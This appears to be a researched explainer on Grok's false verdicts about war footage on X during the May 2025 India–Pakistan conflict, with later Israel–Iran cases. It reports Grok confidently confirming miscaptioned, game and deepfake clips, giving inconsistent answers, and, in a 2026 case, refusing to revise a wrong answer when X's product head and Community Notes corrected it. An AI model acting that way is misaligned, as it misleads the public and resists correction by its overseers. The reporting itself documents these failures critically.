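# Grok's false fact-checks of war footage in the May 2025 India–Pakistan conflict

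## The four-day conflict and how X users came to ask Grok about its footage

India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought for four days in May 2025 in their most serious military crisis in decades. Footage of explosions, burning cities and wrecked aircraft spread immediately on X (formerly Twitter), but much of it came from other countries, other years or a video game. Users who wanted to know whether a clip was real often asked Grok, the chatbot built into X and made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok replied publicly under the post, and some of its answers were wrong.

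### From Pahalgam to the ceasefire

The crisis began on 22 April 2025, when gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, a tourist site in Indian-administered Kashmir. India and Pakistan both claim Kashmir, and a militarised Line of Control has divided it for more than fifty years. According to *India-Pakistan Conflict in Spring 2025* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing, 25 of the dead were Indian Hindu tourists. A little-known militant group, The Resistance Front, appeared to claim responsibility for the attack and then denied involvement. Indian officials regard the group as a front for Lashkar-e-Taiba, which operates from Pakistan. Pakistan denied any role, and India had presented no evidence of a Pakistani link when the briefing appeared on 13 May.

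The day after the attack, India suspended the treaty governing the shared waters of the Indus, on which Pakistan depends. Both countries then cancelled visas for each other's citizens, and Pakistan closed its airspace to Indian airlines, according to an Associated Press timeline in Newsday.

India launched Operation Sindoor shortly after midnight on 7 May, striking nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir. India's defence ministry said the strikes had hit terrorist targets and harmed no civilians. Pakistan said they had killed at least 31 people, including women and children, and that its own forces had shot down five Indian aircraft. Three days of drone, missile and artillery fire followed. On 10 May Pakistan said Indian missiles had struck three of its air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, close to the capital. It fired missiles at Indian positions in return. US President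 Donald Trump announced a ceasefire the same day, and officials on both sides quickly confirmed it. Within hours each side accused the other of breaking it.

The two governments have never agreed on what happened. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), which draws on interviews about the crisis, describes conflicting accounts of how it started, escalated and ended. In Pakistan's account, India staged the Pahalgam attack as a pretext.

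During the four days of fighting, a user who asked whether a photograph showed a downed Rafale was asking about something India flatly denied. Pakistan claimed to have shot down five Indian jets, and later six. India denied the claim at first, then declined to answer, and did not confirm any losses until almost a month after the fighting began. Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), an early reconstruction of the conflict, relies on a *Washington Post* investigation of visible wreckage, which found three crash sites in India and identified two of the planes as a Rafale and a Mirage 2000, types that Pakistan does not fly. The paper concludes that the evidence supports a loss of up to four aircraft.

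### What spread on X

Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), an organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, tracked false claims about the conflict on X from 6 to 11 May for the report *Missiles and misinformation* (2025). The dates are in British time, which puts the first strikes on the evening of 6 May. The researchers identified false claims by hand, using verified news reports, official statements and X's own correction notes. They then used Brandwatch, a social media monitoring tool, to find the posts that had spread each claim furthest. This method shows how far the most successful false claims spread and how X dealt with them, but not what share of all posts about the conflict was false.

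The largest case concerned Karachi, Pakistan's main port city. On the evening of 8 May, a Hindu nationalist account claimed that the entire port was "in ashes". The post received 2 million views and 60,000 likes within days. Other accounts supported the claim with unrelated images, including footage of a plane crash in Philadelphia and stock photographs of the Indian aircraft carrier INS Vikrant firing a missile. ISD identified at least ten Indian news channels that reported an attack on the port based on such posts. On 9 May, the port's official X account also announced heavy damage from an Indian strike. The port blames a hacker for that post.

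People therefore could not rely on television to check what they saw on X. Uzair Rizvi, a fact-checker in Delhi, said in the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* that most of the false stories started on X and spread to TV channels, Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. On 9 May the Hindi channel Times Now Navbharat falsely announced that Indian forces had entered Pakistan. Other channels falsely reported the capture of Islamabad. The news site Global Voices reported that some outlets withdrew the Karachi story and apologised after Mohammed Zubair, a co-founder of the Indian fact-checking site Alt News, challenged it.

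False material also came from Pakistan, including from official accounts. On 8 May a Pakistani government account posted a video montage threatening a "befitting reply" to India. The post, which drew 2.4 million views, included a clip from the video game Arma III.

X's main tool against posts like these is the Community Note, a correction written by X users that appears under a post only when raters who usually disagree find it helpful. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) describes the procedure. A contributor marks a post as potentially misleading or not misleading, explains why and links to sources. Other contributors rate the note, and a scoring program combines their ratings to determine whether it appears. Requiring agreement between opposing sides helps prevent one side from flooding the other's posts with corrections, but agreement takes time, and raters may never reach it when a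 war stirs nationalism on both sides.

ISD found the results erratic. The note under the Pakistani government's post appeared more than 20 hours after the post. The original Karachi post still had no note when ISD published its study on 10 June, although the Philadelphia clip, which supported the same claim, had one within 40 minutes. A photograph of an Indian MiG-29 that had crashed in 2024, which one account passed off as a newly downed Rafale, had a note within ten minutes, but by 27 May the note had disappeared without explanation. Every copy ISD found of a fabricated video of Trump threatening Pakistan carried a "manipulated media" tag. Two popular posts of a fabricated video of Pakistan's military spokesman had no note, and ISD suspects the forgery was harder to establish because of the spokesman's lower profile.

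ISD judged that Grok did little to fill the gap. Users frequently asked it whether claims were real, but it "proved unable to keep up", and some of its verifications came days after the claims. ISD attributes this partly to language models' dependence on accurate and timely data and their tendency to hallucinate, producing fluent statements with no basis in their sources or in fact. The other reason it gives is that the facts themselves were in dispute. In one reply, Grok said only that "both sides' conflicting narratives make the situation complex", which was not a bad answer given what the two governments were saying. ISD based its judgement of Grok on examples and did not publish a count of right and wrong replies or an error rate.

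### How Grok came to answer in public

Grok runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, and often images, that produces answers by predicting what is likely to come next. X users could already chat with it for free before the spring of 2025, as heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* noted. On 7 March, Musk announced that "Ask @grok" was live, in a post that the technology site Kocpc (2025) reproduced. This feature mattered for the war because it let users reply to any post with @grok and a question and receive an answer in the same thread. "@grok is this true?" became the standard question. Unlike an answer in a private chat, Grok's reply appeared under the disputed post, where anyone could read it.

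Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, also give 7 March as the date of Grok's integration into X, and DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* describes Grok as free across the platform from that month. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, in *Grok in the Wild*, say it opened to all users in early August 2025. Since Bobek and colleagues collected their exchanges between March and May, the August date more likely marks a change in the limits on unpaid accounts. Tagging Grok does not always produce a reply, and Mei and colleagues found that it answered about 62 percent of requests in the autumn of 2025.

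X has since restricted the access to Grok that users had during the conflict. On 12 March 2026 Pluboard's *X puts ‘Ask Grok’ AI replies behind paywall for premium users* (2026) reported that only paying subscribers could now summon Grok in a thread. Landymore, in *Elon Musk Just Made a Small Change That Speaks Volumes*, described the same restriction and linked it to upheaval at xAI, which Musk's rocket company SpaceX had recently acquired. (Grok's maker is now called SpaceXAI, as in the title of Godwin's *SpaceXAI's Grok* (2026).) According to Wack and Warren, X had loosened the rule by October 2026, limiting Grok's replies to Premium subscribers only at times of high demand.

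### Why people asked a chatbot

X users in India had already started to treat Grok as a fact-checking tool, according to Techpoint Africa, which cites the technology site TechCrunch. The Reuters Institute article describes people turning to Grok in May when news organisations claimed that Indian troops had crossed the border or that Karachi's port was in ruins.

The Indian government restricted access to some of the sources that might have contradicted those stories. After the Pahalgam attack it blocked about a dozen Pakistani YouTube channels, including that of the established newspaper *Dawn*. During the fighting it ordered X to block some 8,000 accounts within India. It also blocked The Wire, an independent Indian news site, for about 24 hours, until the site took down an article on Pakistan's claim, which India denied, to have shot down a French-made Indian jet.

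A small number of professional fact-checkers were working through a vast amount of material. Rizvi had examined about 70 pieces of misinformation by the end of 7 May, the first day of the conflict. BOOM, another Indian fact-checking site, published partial findings before a full article was ready because it had to be both quick and accurate. Reviewing earlier research, Bobek and colleagues describe expert fact-checking as generally accurate but unable to keep up with the volume and speed of posts.

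Platforms had meanwhile been handing fact-checking to their users. X removed its "state-affiliated" labels from accounts in 2023, and in January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would move away from paying outside fact-checkers and towards notes written by users. Meta's decision did not apply to X, so it explains little about why X users tagged Grok in May. The removal of X's labels is more relevant, because they had helped readers see when a news source had ties to a government.

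Community Notes also could not confirm that war footage was genuine, because, as Wack and Warren point out, X displays only notes that mark a post as misleading. Users who doubted a genuine video could get that confirmation from Grok. Fact-checkers at Alt News observe that Grok "almost always responds with an eloquent, confident answer", which leaves users satisfied.

### How a person checks a clip, and how Grok answers

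A fact-checker who receives a video of a burning airbase usually starts by running still frames from it through a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture online. The checker then looks for the earliest upload. If that upload predates the supposed event, the video cannot show that event. If no older copy turns up, the clip is probably new, but it may still show another place or no real event.

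The checker looks at visible details such as the language on signs, markings on aircraft, uniforms, weather and trees. Some of these details allow geolocation, which means identifying the filming location by matching the footage to maps, satellite images or known photographs. The line of a runway or the shape of a terminal roof can be enough. The checker can also compare the footage with other recordings of the same event.

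That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI* describes a later example. The American channel MSNBC showed footage of a crowd in October 2025, and a false claim, which the site traces to Grok, said the footage was from the 2017 Women's March. Reverse image searches found no copy from before October 2025. Film of the 2017 march showed the same location but with different foliage on the trees, and local outlets' recordings of the 2025 event matched MSNBC's footage.

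Fact-checkers need other tools to detect fabricated speech. In May 2025, videos circulated in which Prime Minister Narendra Modi and two of his ministers seemed to say things they had never said. BOOM extracted the audio, ran it through several detectors on an open platform at the University at Buffalo, and published an account of its method.

According to X, Grok decides for each question whether to search public X posts and the web, then composes a reply by predicting one word after another. X's description of the process doesn't mention searching for earlier copies of a frame or comparing the footage with a map. If a fact-checker has already published a finding about the clip, the web search may turn it up, and Grok can base a correct reply on it. Otherwise, the search will tend to return reports about the event named in the caption, and those reports may be accurate even if the clip is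 false. On 10 May, for example, Pakistan's own military said that Indian missiles had targeted Nur Khan air base, so a search on the subject would have found credible news of a strike there whatever the video showed.

X warns that Grok "may confidently provide factually incorrect information" and advises users to verify its answers, but the answers often give them little to start from. A published fact-check normally links to an older copy of the footage or a matching photograph, so readers can repeat the work. In a sample of Grok's answers to verification requests from January and February 2026, Wack and Warren found that 30.4 percent named a source or gave a link, 59.8 percent referred to unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8 percent offered no evidence. Only about one in twenty of the answered requests concerned the authenticity of a picture or video, so the figures describe Grok's answers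 in general more than its answers about footage.

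## What Grok said about each clip and what the clip showed

A report by the news agency AFP, an explainer from BOOM and a later article from Alt News together describe Grok's mistakes about seven clips linked to the conflict, or six if BOOM and Alt News were describing the same video-game footage. None of the clips showed the fighting. Four were miscaptioned but genuine recordings of another place and time. Two came from video games, and one was a deepfake, a video altered with AI so that a real person seems to say something they never said.

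| Kind | What users shared it as | What it showed | Grok's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned | Nur Khan air base after an Indian strike | Khartoum airport, Sudan; online by 31 March 2025 | A missile strike on Nur Khan (exact words unknown) |
| Miscaptioned | India under Pakistani attack | A fire in Nepal, probably in Kathmandu in March 2025 | "Likely" Pakistan's response to Indian strikes |
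| Miscaptioned | Karachi or Lahore after an Indian attack | A plane crash in Philadelphia, 31 January 2025 | "Likely" the aftermath of Indian strikes |
| Miscaptioned | An Indian attack on Sialkot | A wildfire in Viña del Mar, Chile, February 2024 | An attack on Sialkot (exact words not published) |
| Game footage | India shooting down a Pakistani JF-17 jet | Gameplay, probably from Arma III | "Likely" a real shoot-down |
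| Game footage | A dogfight during Operation Sindoor | An unnamed video game | Real footage (exact words not published) |
| Deepfake | Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets | A December 2024 briefing with an AI-generated voice | An official press conference, with "no evidence" of AI |

### Miscaptioned footage

On 11 May, the day after the ceasefire announcement, Air Marshal A. K. Bharti of the Indian air force listed Nur Khan among the Pakistani bases that India had hit. Soon afterwards, X users began sharing a video of wrecked aircraft on a tarmac, captioned with the base's name and the words "the damage is huge".

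Alt News saw only wrecked passenger planes in the video, nothing that resembled a fighter jet, and at 52 seconds it spotted the word "Sudan" on one plane's tail. A reverse image search on a few frames led to an Instagram account about African aviation, which had posted the same video on 31 March 2025, more than five weeks before India's first strikes. A longer version, posted on X the same day, showed the name of Blue Bird Aviation, a private Sudanese airline, on a damaged plane and on a workshop sign.

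BOOM (2025) found the name of a second Sudanese airline, Tarco, on an airport structure in the longer video. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator consulted by BOOM, geolocated the footage to Khartoum International Airport and used satellite images to narrow down the date of filming. One plane destroyed in the video was still intact on 30 November 2024 and looked damaged by February 2025, so the video was probably filmed after November. The Instagram caption, which attributed the destruction to clashes in May 2023 between Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, therefore seems to be wrong about at least that plane. BOOM could not establish how the aircraft were wrecked.

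Grok's answer is much less well documented. The only record is one sentence in *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025), an AFP report printed by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, which says Grok identified the footage as a missile strike on Nur Khan. AFP does not quote or date the reply. The fact-checks by Alt News and BOOM do not mention it, and no archived copy has turned up. The date would matter because Sharon (2025), in *Aftermath of Indian strike on Pak’s Nur Khan airbase caught on camera?*, had traced the clip to Khartoum by the evening of 12 May. Without it, we cannot tell whether Grok answered before anyone had published a correction or missed one.

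AFP also reported that Grok said footage of a burning building in Nepal "likely" showed Pakistan's military response to the Indian strikes. Only that word of the reply survives. AFP does not identify the clip, but the best candidate is one that the Indian news site The Quint traced to Kathmandu in *Does This Video Show Buildings Burning in India Due To Pakistani Attacks?*. An X user had posted it with the words "Good morning india" and a hashtag for Operation Bunyan-un-Marsoos, Pakistan's name for its counter-attack of 10 May. The Quint reported that the post had more than 400,000 views. Its reverse image search led to news reports of violent pro-monarchy protests in Nepal in March 2025. One report identified the burnt site as the Herb Production and Processing Company, and The Quint matched the buildings in the clip to pictures of the company's premises on Google Maps.

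Grok's full reply about the Philadelphia clip survives. The 37-second clip, which circulated from 8 May, shows parked cars amid flames. Someone had added a voice in Hindi or Urdu telling residents to take their children and elderly relatives and leave. The Bengali channel ABP Ananda broadcast it as footage of Karachi, which an anchor described as completely destroyed. Other users captioned it as Lahore. The most successful post that ISD found with this footage had 2.9 million views and 23,000 likes, but there is no evidence that users questioned Grok under that post.

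One post that did prompt a question to Grok named no city. Its caption read "Asif Munir's worst nightmare", apparently a misspelt reference to Pakistan's army chief. According to Alt News, Grok replied that the video "likely shows the aftermath of Indian missile strikes in Pakistan". Grok itself introduced the names Bahawalpur and Muridke, and said the fires and debris matched news reports. It then advised caution because of "a possible unrelated frame", giving a "DUNKIN" sign as the example.

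The Dunkin' sign was the best clue in the video, but Grok treated it as a stray frame in otherwise plausible footage of Pakistan. The sign proves little by itself, since the chain has branches in many countries. Alt News, however, had already used a reverse image search to find posts from 1 February about a medical jet that had crashed in Philadelphia, including a YouTube video with the same pictures. Its original fact-check noted that the person filming seems to be walking into a Dunkin' Donuts shop, which Alt News then geolocated to that city. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, dates the crash to 31 January and puts the death toll at eight.

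The Chilean clip had a longer history of false captions. In March 2024 an X account passed it off as a fire in Texas, and in April Iran's state news agency presented it as Iranian missiles hitting southern Israel. Alt News found that in May 2025 Pakistani accounts presented it as a strike on an Indian military base in Amritsar, while Indian accounts, including one belonging to a politician from the ruling BJP, presented it as an Indian attack on Sialkot in Pakistan. Alt News established only that the footage was at least a year old, but Das (2025), in *Video Of Chile Wildfire Viral As Visuals Of Indian Attack On Sialkot*, traced it to Viña del Mar in Chile. A resident of Viña del Mar had complained under one of the Texas posts that the city was theirs. A search in Spanish then found the video on a Chilean outlet's page from 4 February 2024, and BOOM found the location on Google Maps.

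*Why Grok's AI Fact-Checks On Operation Sindoor Cannot Be Trusted* (Chowdhury, 2025) says that Grok accepted the Sialkot caption, and links to an archived copy of the reply without quoting it. Geo News' *Viral clips falsely claim to show Indian airstrikes on Sialkot, Rawalpindi* notes that in 2024 AFP's fact-checkers had traced the clip to Chile. A correct answer had therefore been online since the year before the war, so haste does not excuse this error, though it might excuse the Khartoum one.

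### Game footage

On 7 May several X accounts shared a clip in which a rapid-firing gun on the ground seems to bring down a jet. They claimed that Indian forces had shot down a JF-17, a fighter that Pakistan flies. One post had over 3 million views when Alt News checked it. A user asked Grok for a fact-check under another post, which had over 1 million views.

Grok answered that several Indian outlets, including India TV and Oneindia, had reported the downing of a JF-17, and that the video "likely depicts this event". It noted that Pakistan had not confirmed any loss and urged caution, but concluded that "evidence leans toward the claim being true". Grok reasonably attributed the shoot-down to Indian media and mentioned the lack of confirmation from Pakistan, but it was wrong to infer from the reports that the video showed the shoot-down.

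Alt News used a reverse image search to trace the clip to an Instagram page that had posted it on 30 March. The clip therefore cannot show Operation Sindoor, which began in May. The page's owner had categorised the page as "Gamer" and had posted other videos in the same style. The Quint found very similar scenes in videos from Arma III, the game in the Pakistani government's montage. Neither outlet found the exact gameplay recording, so the attribution to Arma III is a strong inference but unconfirmed.

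TweakTown's *Viral footage of downed fighter jet turns out to be gameplay* describes another post with the same claim and 3.4 million views, and reports that an AI summary from Grok called the claim false. The two posts appear to have carried the same footage, in which case Grok gave opposite verdicts on it. A Community Note under the second post also identified the game. Grok may have drawn on that note, though TweakTown does not mention which came first.

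BOOM's explainer also mentions a video-game clip of a dogfight between fighter aircraft, which Grok misidentified as real footage of the operation. Chowdhury does not quote the reply or identify the clip. It could be the JF-17 video, although that video shows a gun on the ground firing at jets rather than jets fighting each other.

### The deepfake of Pakistan's spokesman

Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, who heads the Pakistani military's public relations branch, ISPR, briefed the press throughout the conflict. On 8 May a video appeared in which he seemed to admit that Pakistan had lost two JF-17s. The two most popular posts of the video that ISD found, both from verified accounts, had 824,800 and 365,000 views by 14 May.

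A user tagged Grok under one copy of the video, in a post the user has since deleted. The same day, Grok replied that the video appeared to come from an official ISPR press conference and that "There is no evidence suggesting it is AI-generated." It added that the content agreed with official statements in credible media, and named the Indian broadcaster NDTV. This was the firmest of the surviving replies. It also did more harm than a wrong guess about a fire would have, because it reassured the user about AI generation, which was what made the video false.

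BOOM published its own finding the next day. In *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*, Chatterjee explains that a reverse image search led to a Facebook broadcast of 27 December 2024 with the same background and the same journalists in the room. This showed that the pictures were old but did not establish what Chaudhry had said. BOOM therefore consulted Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, whose detection models flagged the voice as AI-generated. Farid also found clear mismatches between the sound and the mouth movements, a sign that someone had altered the lips to fit a new voice. A separate audio detector, Hiya, gave the voice only a 2 percent match with live human speech.

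When BOOM published, no official source had confirmed the loss of the two jets, so Grok had no official statement about it to check the video against. Alt News found that several outlets had published stories based on the forged video and then deleted them. Nobody has shown that Grok relied on those stories, but a search for corroboration could have returned reports based only on the deepfake.

Grok also made mistakes about photographs after the ceasefire. On 22 May it misidentified the journalist Rana Ayyub, pictured with two film-industry figures, as Jyoti Rani Malhotra, a YouTuber whom Indian police had arrested days earlier on suspicion of spying for Pakistan. It also accepted as genuine two doctored photographs that placed the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi beside Malhotra. Chowdhury collected these replies too, though they concern the aftermath of the conflict rather than footage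 of it.

### The limits of the record

These cases are reliable examples of Grok's errors, but they can't be used to estimate how often it was wrong. Journalists and fact-checkers chose them because Grok was wrong, and nobody has counted the times it was right. Chowdhury, whose article is otherwise harsh, acknowledges that many of Grok's fact-checks of the conflict were accurate. LatestLY (2025), an Indian news site, reported on 9 May that Grok had flagged several posts about the supposed attack on Karachi port as misleading.

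No one has published an error rate for Grok in this conflict. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) measured Grok's performance in the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, and its figures don't measure Grok's accuracy in the May conflict. DFRLab mentions the India–Pakistan errors only as background.

The seven clips are also not enough to determine which kind of false footage Grok handles worst. Four of them were miscaptioned, but so was much of the material fact-checkers examined. BOOM published 101 fact-checks in May 2025, 69 of them about the conflict. Of the 101, 64.4 percent dealt with old or unrelated material and about 13 percent with AI. A list of Grok's errors drawn from that work would contain mostly miscaptioned clips even if Grok were equally bad at judging every kind of false footage.

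Only Grok's replies about the Philadelphia clip, the JF-17 and the spokesman survive at any length, and BOOM's text of the spokesman reply breaks off mid-sentence. Grok wrote "likely" in the first two and in the fragment about Nepal. Those answers favored the wrong conclusion, and a hurried reader would have taken them as confirmation, but they did not state outright that the footage was real. There is no way to tell whether Grok also hedged about the Khartoum clip. The view counts are for the posts that carried the footage. It is unknown how many people read or believed Grok's replies.

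Neither xAI nor X appears to have commented on any of these errors. The AFP report in Dawn contains no response about them, but it does say that xAI blamed an "unauthorised modification" for a different failure, in which Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. Chowdhury asked Grok itself about fact-checking, and it replied that its accuracy "depends on available online data", which is not a statement from xAI. X also did not respond to later requests for comment, one for a story about AI and the Israel–Iran war that Michigan Public (2025) carried in June and one from Full Fact about other mistakes by Grok.

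## The case against relying on chatbots to check footage in a crisis

Critics of chatbot fact-checking argue that the facts are often missing early in a crisis, that Grok treats news of an event as proof that a clip shows it, that different users get different answers, and that people then cite those answers as evidence. They do not say that Grok is always wrong. Prateek Waghre, a technology policy researcher whom Chowdhury interviewed for BOOM, accepts that language models are useful where little is at stake and someone can easily correct a mistake. With war footage, the stakes are high and mistakes are hard to correct.

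### Missing facts

Waghre argues that language models cannot produce reliable facts "where they don't exist", as is often the case while events are unfolding. Waghre regards a model's correct answers as incidental because it has no concept of sticking to the truth. BOOM adds that Grok relies on what is already online and verifies nothing independently.

The deepfake of Pakistan's military spokesman fits Waghre's argument, because BOOM had not yet exposed it when Grok labeled it genuine. The Chilean and Philadelphia clips do not fit, because earlier copies of both were already online and Grok either did not find them or did not connect them with the pictures.

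There is also evidence that chatbots' correct answers are more than luck, at least for written news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026: Grok 4, GPT-5, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers asked 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting in six languages. Grok 4 answered 95.0 percent correctly, second only to Gemini 3 Flash. Without web search, its accuracy on the US and Canadian questions fell by 46 percentage points, the largest drop of any model.

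Grok is therefore good at fresh news once a reporter has published it and much worse when there is no report to find, which supports Waghre's point about missing facts. However, the test is a poor guide to how Grok handles war footage, because all the questions were in text and each had its answer in a published article. The researchers also used the models through APIs, which are interfaces for programmers, so they did not test the version of Grok that replies on X.

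Every chatbot scored lowest in Hindi, one of the languages in which false claims about the May conflict circulated. They averaged 79.3 percent in Hindi, against 88.9 to 91.3 percent in the other five languages. They could read Hindi well enough, but their searches often returned English pages on the same subject with different details. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7 percent, English-language sources gave 10 to 12 percent, and the answer came from the English sources. Part of the gap reflects the local subjects that BBC Hindi covers. The researchers also sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English pages.

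A chatbot that lacks the facts could decline to answer, but NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that chatbots had largely stopped doing so. In 2024 most of them declined many questions about news and politics. A year later they answered every prompt, and the share of responses containing false information had risen from 18 to 35 percent, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Ordinary users probably see fewer errors, because some of NewsGuard's prompts imitate people trying to produce falsehoods. NewsGuard told the German broadcaster DW that the rate for neutral or leading questions was around 16 percent.

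### News of an event as proof of a clip

Several of Grok's errors in May came from the same faulty inference. A user tags Grok under a clip whose caption names an event, such as the shooting down of a JF-17. Grok finds articles about the event, detects something in the clip that fits, such as a jet, a fire or wreckage, and concludes that the clip "likely" shows the event.

News articles about a conflict don't show that a clip of it is genuine. People who want attention attach old footage to whatever is in the news, so the same articles would exist if the clip were recycled. An earlier upload or a matching location would help tell the two apart, because those are facts about the clip itself. A lack of coverage can still count against a clip. If nobody has reported a strike that thousands of people must have seen, footage of it is suspect, although early in a war reporters may just not have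 arrived yet.

DFRLab found that Grok made the same inference during the Israel–Iran war of June 2025. In several replies, Grok relied on reporting by CBS News, Newsweek and CNN to label an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv as real. The reporting was accurate, so better news sources would not have prevented the mistake.

A false caption resembles a question with a false premise. Suzgun and colleagues tested such questions separately. They changed one detail in true stories, for example by crediting a statistic to the wrong organisation, and asked each of four chatbots 100 questions in English based on the altered versions. Accuracy fell to 70 percent for Grok 4, 55 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, 46 percent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 19 percent for GPT-5. According to the researchers, the models treat the user's version of events as true and then look for material that fits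 it.

Grok performed best but still detected only 59 percent of the false premises, so this weakness is not unique to it. It often answered correctly because its search found the right article, with no sign that it had detected the false premise. If no one has traced a video's origin, there may be no such article.

Alex Mahadevan, director of the Poynter Institute's media literacy project MediaWise, said in Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* that Grok's guess about what an image shows also depends partly on the wording of the question. Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking site, compared Grok's answers about an AI-generated video of missiles raining down. The English answer described it as real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave it a date, while the Arabic answer linked it to Gaza and described it as unrelated to Iran. Mahadevan advises users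 to ask only about what is visible, such as any text on a sign, because "Is this real?" leads the model to guess beyond the image.

### Different answers to the same question

Even users who ask about the same post in the same language can get opposite answers. DFRLab collected about 450,000 posts that Grok published in English, Arabic and Spanish between 12 and 15 June 2025. Using the language model GPT-4.1, the researchers classified nearly 130,000 of them as being about the Israel–Iran conflict, and almost half of those dealt with misinformation and verification. The figures for wrong answers, however, come from replies about a single AI-generated video.

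The video, which had more than 6.8 million views, supposedly showed Ben Gurion airport near Tel Aviv in ruins. The uploader insisted it was real, tagged Grok, and challenged users to check it with Grok. Grok called the video "likely fabricated". Users still tagged Grok 353 times to ask about the video, and Grok replied 312 times.

Grok's replies alternated between confirming and denying the damage, sometimes within the same minute. Some attributed it to a Houthi missile that had hit the airport area on 4 May. Others placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Grok also said the footage contained the text "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", when the only text is "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. Even the narrow question that Mahadevan recommends could therefore have produced a wrong answer.

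Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31 percent of Grok's replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Including replies that said it showed damage at another airport raises the figure to 34 percent. Both percentages cover only the replies before the note, not all 312. The earliest screenshot of the note is from 2:39 pm Eastern time, and Grok began citing the note at 2:40. It cited the note 67 times when saying the video was inauthentic, but some later replies still called the footage real.

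About two-thirds of the early replies did not endorse the video, but someone who asks once cannot tell which kind of reply they got. The variation also makes errors hard to correct. A fact-checking site that gets a clip wrong can amend one article, whereas Grok's mistakes are spread across dozens of threads.

Grok was more consistent on a written rumour that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. DFRLab examined more than 170 of its replies, and in all of them Grok said it could not verify the claim. So Grok was not inconsistent on every claim, and it could decline to give a verdict during a war.

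### Verdicts that become evidence

Grok answers in public, so a wrong verdict can persuade people other than the user who asked. AFP's report on Grok's errors in the May conflict, published by the South African broadcaster eNCA, describes an AI-generated video of a giant anaconda swimming in the Amazon. Grok called the video "genuine" and cited credible-sounding scientific expeditions. AFP's fact-checkers in Latin America found that many users then cited Grok's assessment as evidence that the snake was real.

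RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* describes cases from the summer of 2025 in which users used Grok's errors to dispute real photographs. In July, Grok said that a picture of a girl seeking food in Gaza showed a Yazidi girl in Syria in 2014, and users called for X to flag the authentic image as misinformation. In August, it identified an AFP photograph of a severely malnourished nine-year-old in Gaza City as a picture from Yemen in 2018. People then accused a French lawmaker of spreading disinformation for sharing the photograph.

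These cases show that people use Grok's verdicts as evidence, but not how many people changed their minds. Some who cited Grok may have already made up their minds and wanted support in an argument.

Grok often hedges with words like "likely", which a careful reader could take as a warning, but the hedge tends to disappear when someone repeats the answer. On 8 May 2025 Grok told a user that an anaconda video "appears to be original, likely showing" a snake that a biologist had filmed on a 2024 expedition. LatestLY printed the reply under the heading "Grok Confirms the Authenticity". The video may be the one AFP examined, though nobody has confirmed that.

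The hedge is also a weak guide for readers of the original reply. Grok used "likely" both when it wrongly accepted the JF-17 clip and when it rightly doubted the airport video. Mediaite's *‘FFS!’ Musk Forced to Shut Down Wild Claim* describes a forged screenshot of an insulting post by Musk. Grok replied that the post "likely existed and was deleted", but also that it could not verify this. If it could not verify the post, it had no good reason to lean either way. For most of the May clips, too, Grok's evidence supported the answer "I cannot tell". Hedges would protect readers if the claims Grok called likely usually proved true, but nobody has tested that for its answers about the May footage.

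### The same faults in 2026

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, X users again turned to Grok. On 5 March Musk encouraged them to use it to "fact check and ask questions about any post". By then Grok had been answering in public for a year, but some of its errors were at least as serious as those of May 2025.

On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 160 people, most of them young children. Grok, which had previously passed old footage as new, now dismissed new footage as old. Chandra (2026), in *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?*, an article for BOOM, collected its replies from 1 March. Grok first attributed a video of the damaged school to the 2014 Taliban attack on a school in Peshawar and cited an NBC News link as proof. When a user objected that the NBC footage looked nothing like the video,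 Grok replied that the smoke, the debris and a silver car "all match exactly". It told other users that the video came from a 2021 attack in Kabul. Later the same day it told some users, correctly, that the video was from Minab.

The investigative reporter Nilo Tabrizy geolocated the building to Minab. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) records that Grok also gave other users accurate answers about the strike. But its wrong answers did particular harm because some X users were claiming that the strike had never happened. Grok told one person flatly that there had been no US or Israeli strike on an Iranian school.

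Community Notes, which had helped with the airport video, did not always help in 2026. In one case described by RTÉ, Grok said a genuine video of fire running along drainage canals in Tehran showed a 2017 wildfire in Los Angeles. Users added notes to Grok's reply and showed it footage of the 2017 fire for comparison. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, told it to revise its answer to match the notes. Grok replied that it had rechecked its sources and that the clip still matched the Los Angeles fire.

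In the same month, Grok said that a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station showed Tel Aviv. It also insisted that a real photograph of the fire was AI-generated, according to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026). Making Grok quicker to call footage fake would therefore replace some errors with others.

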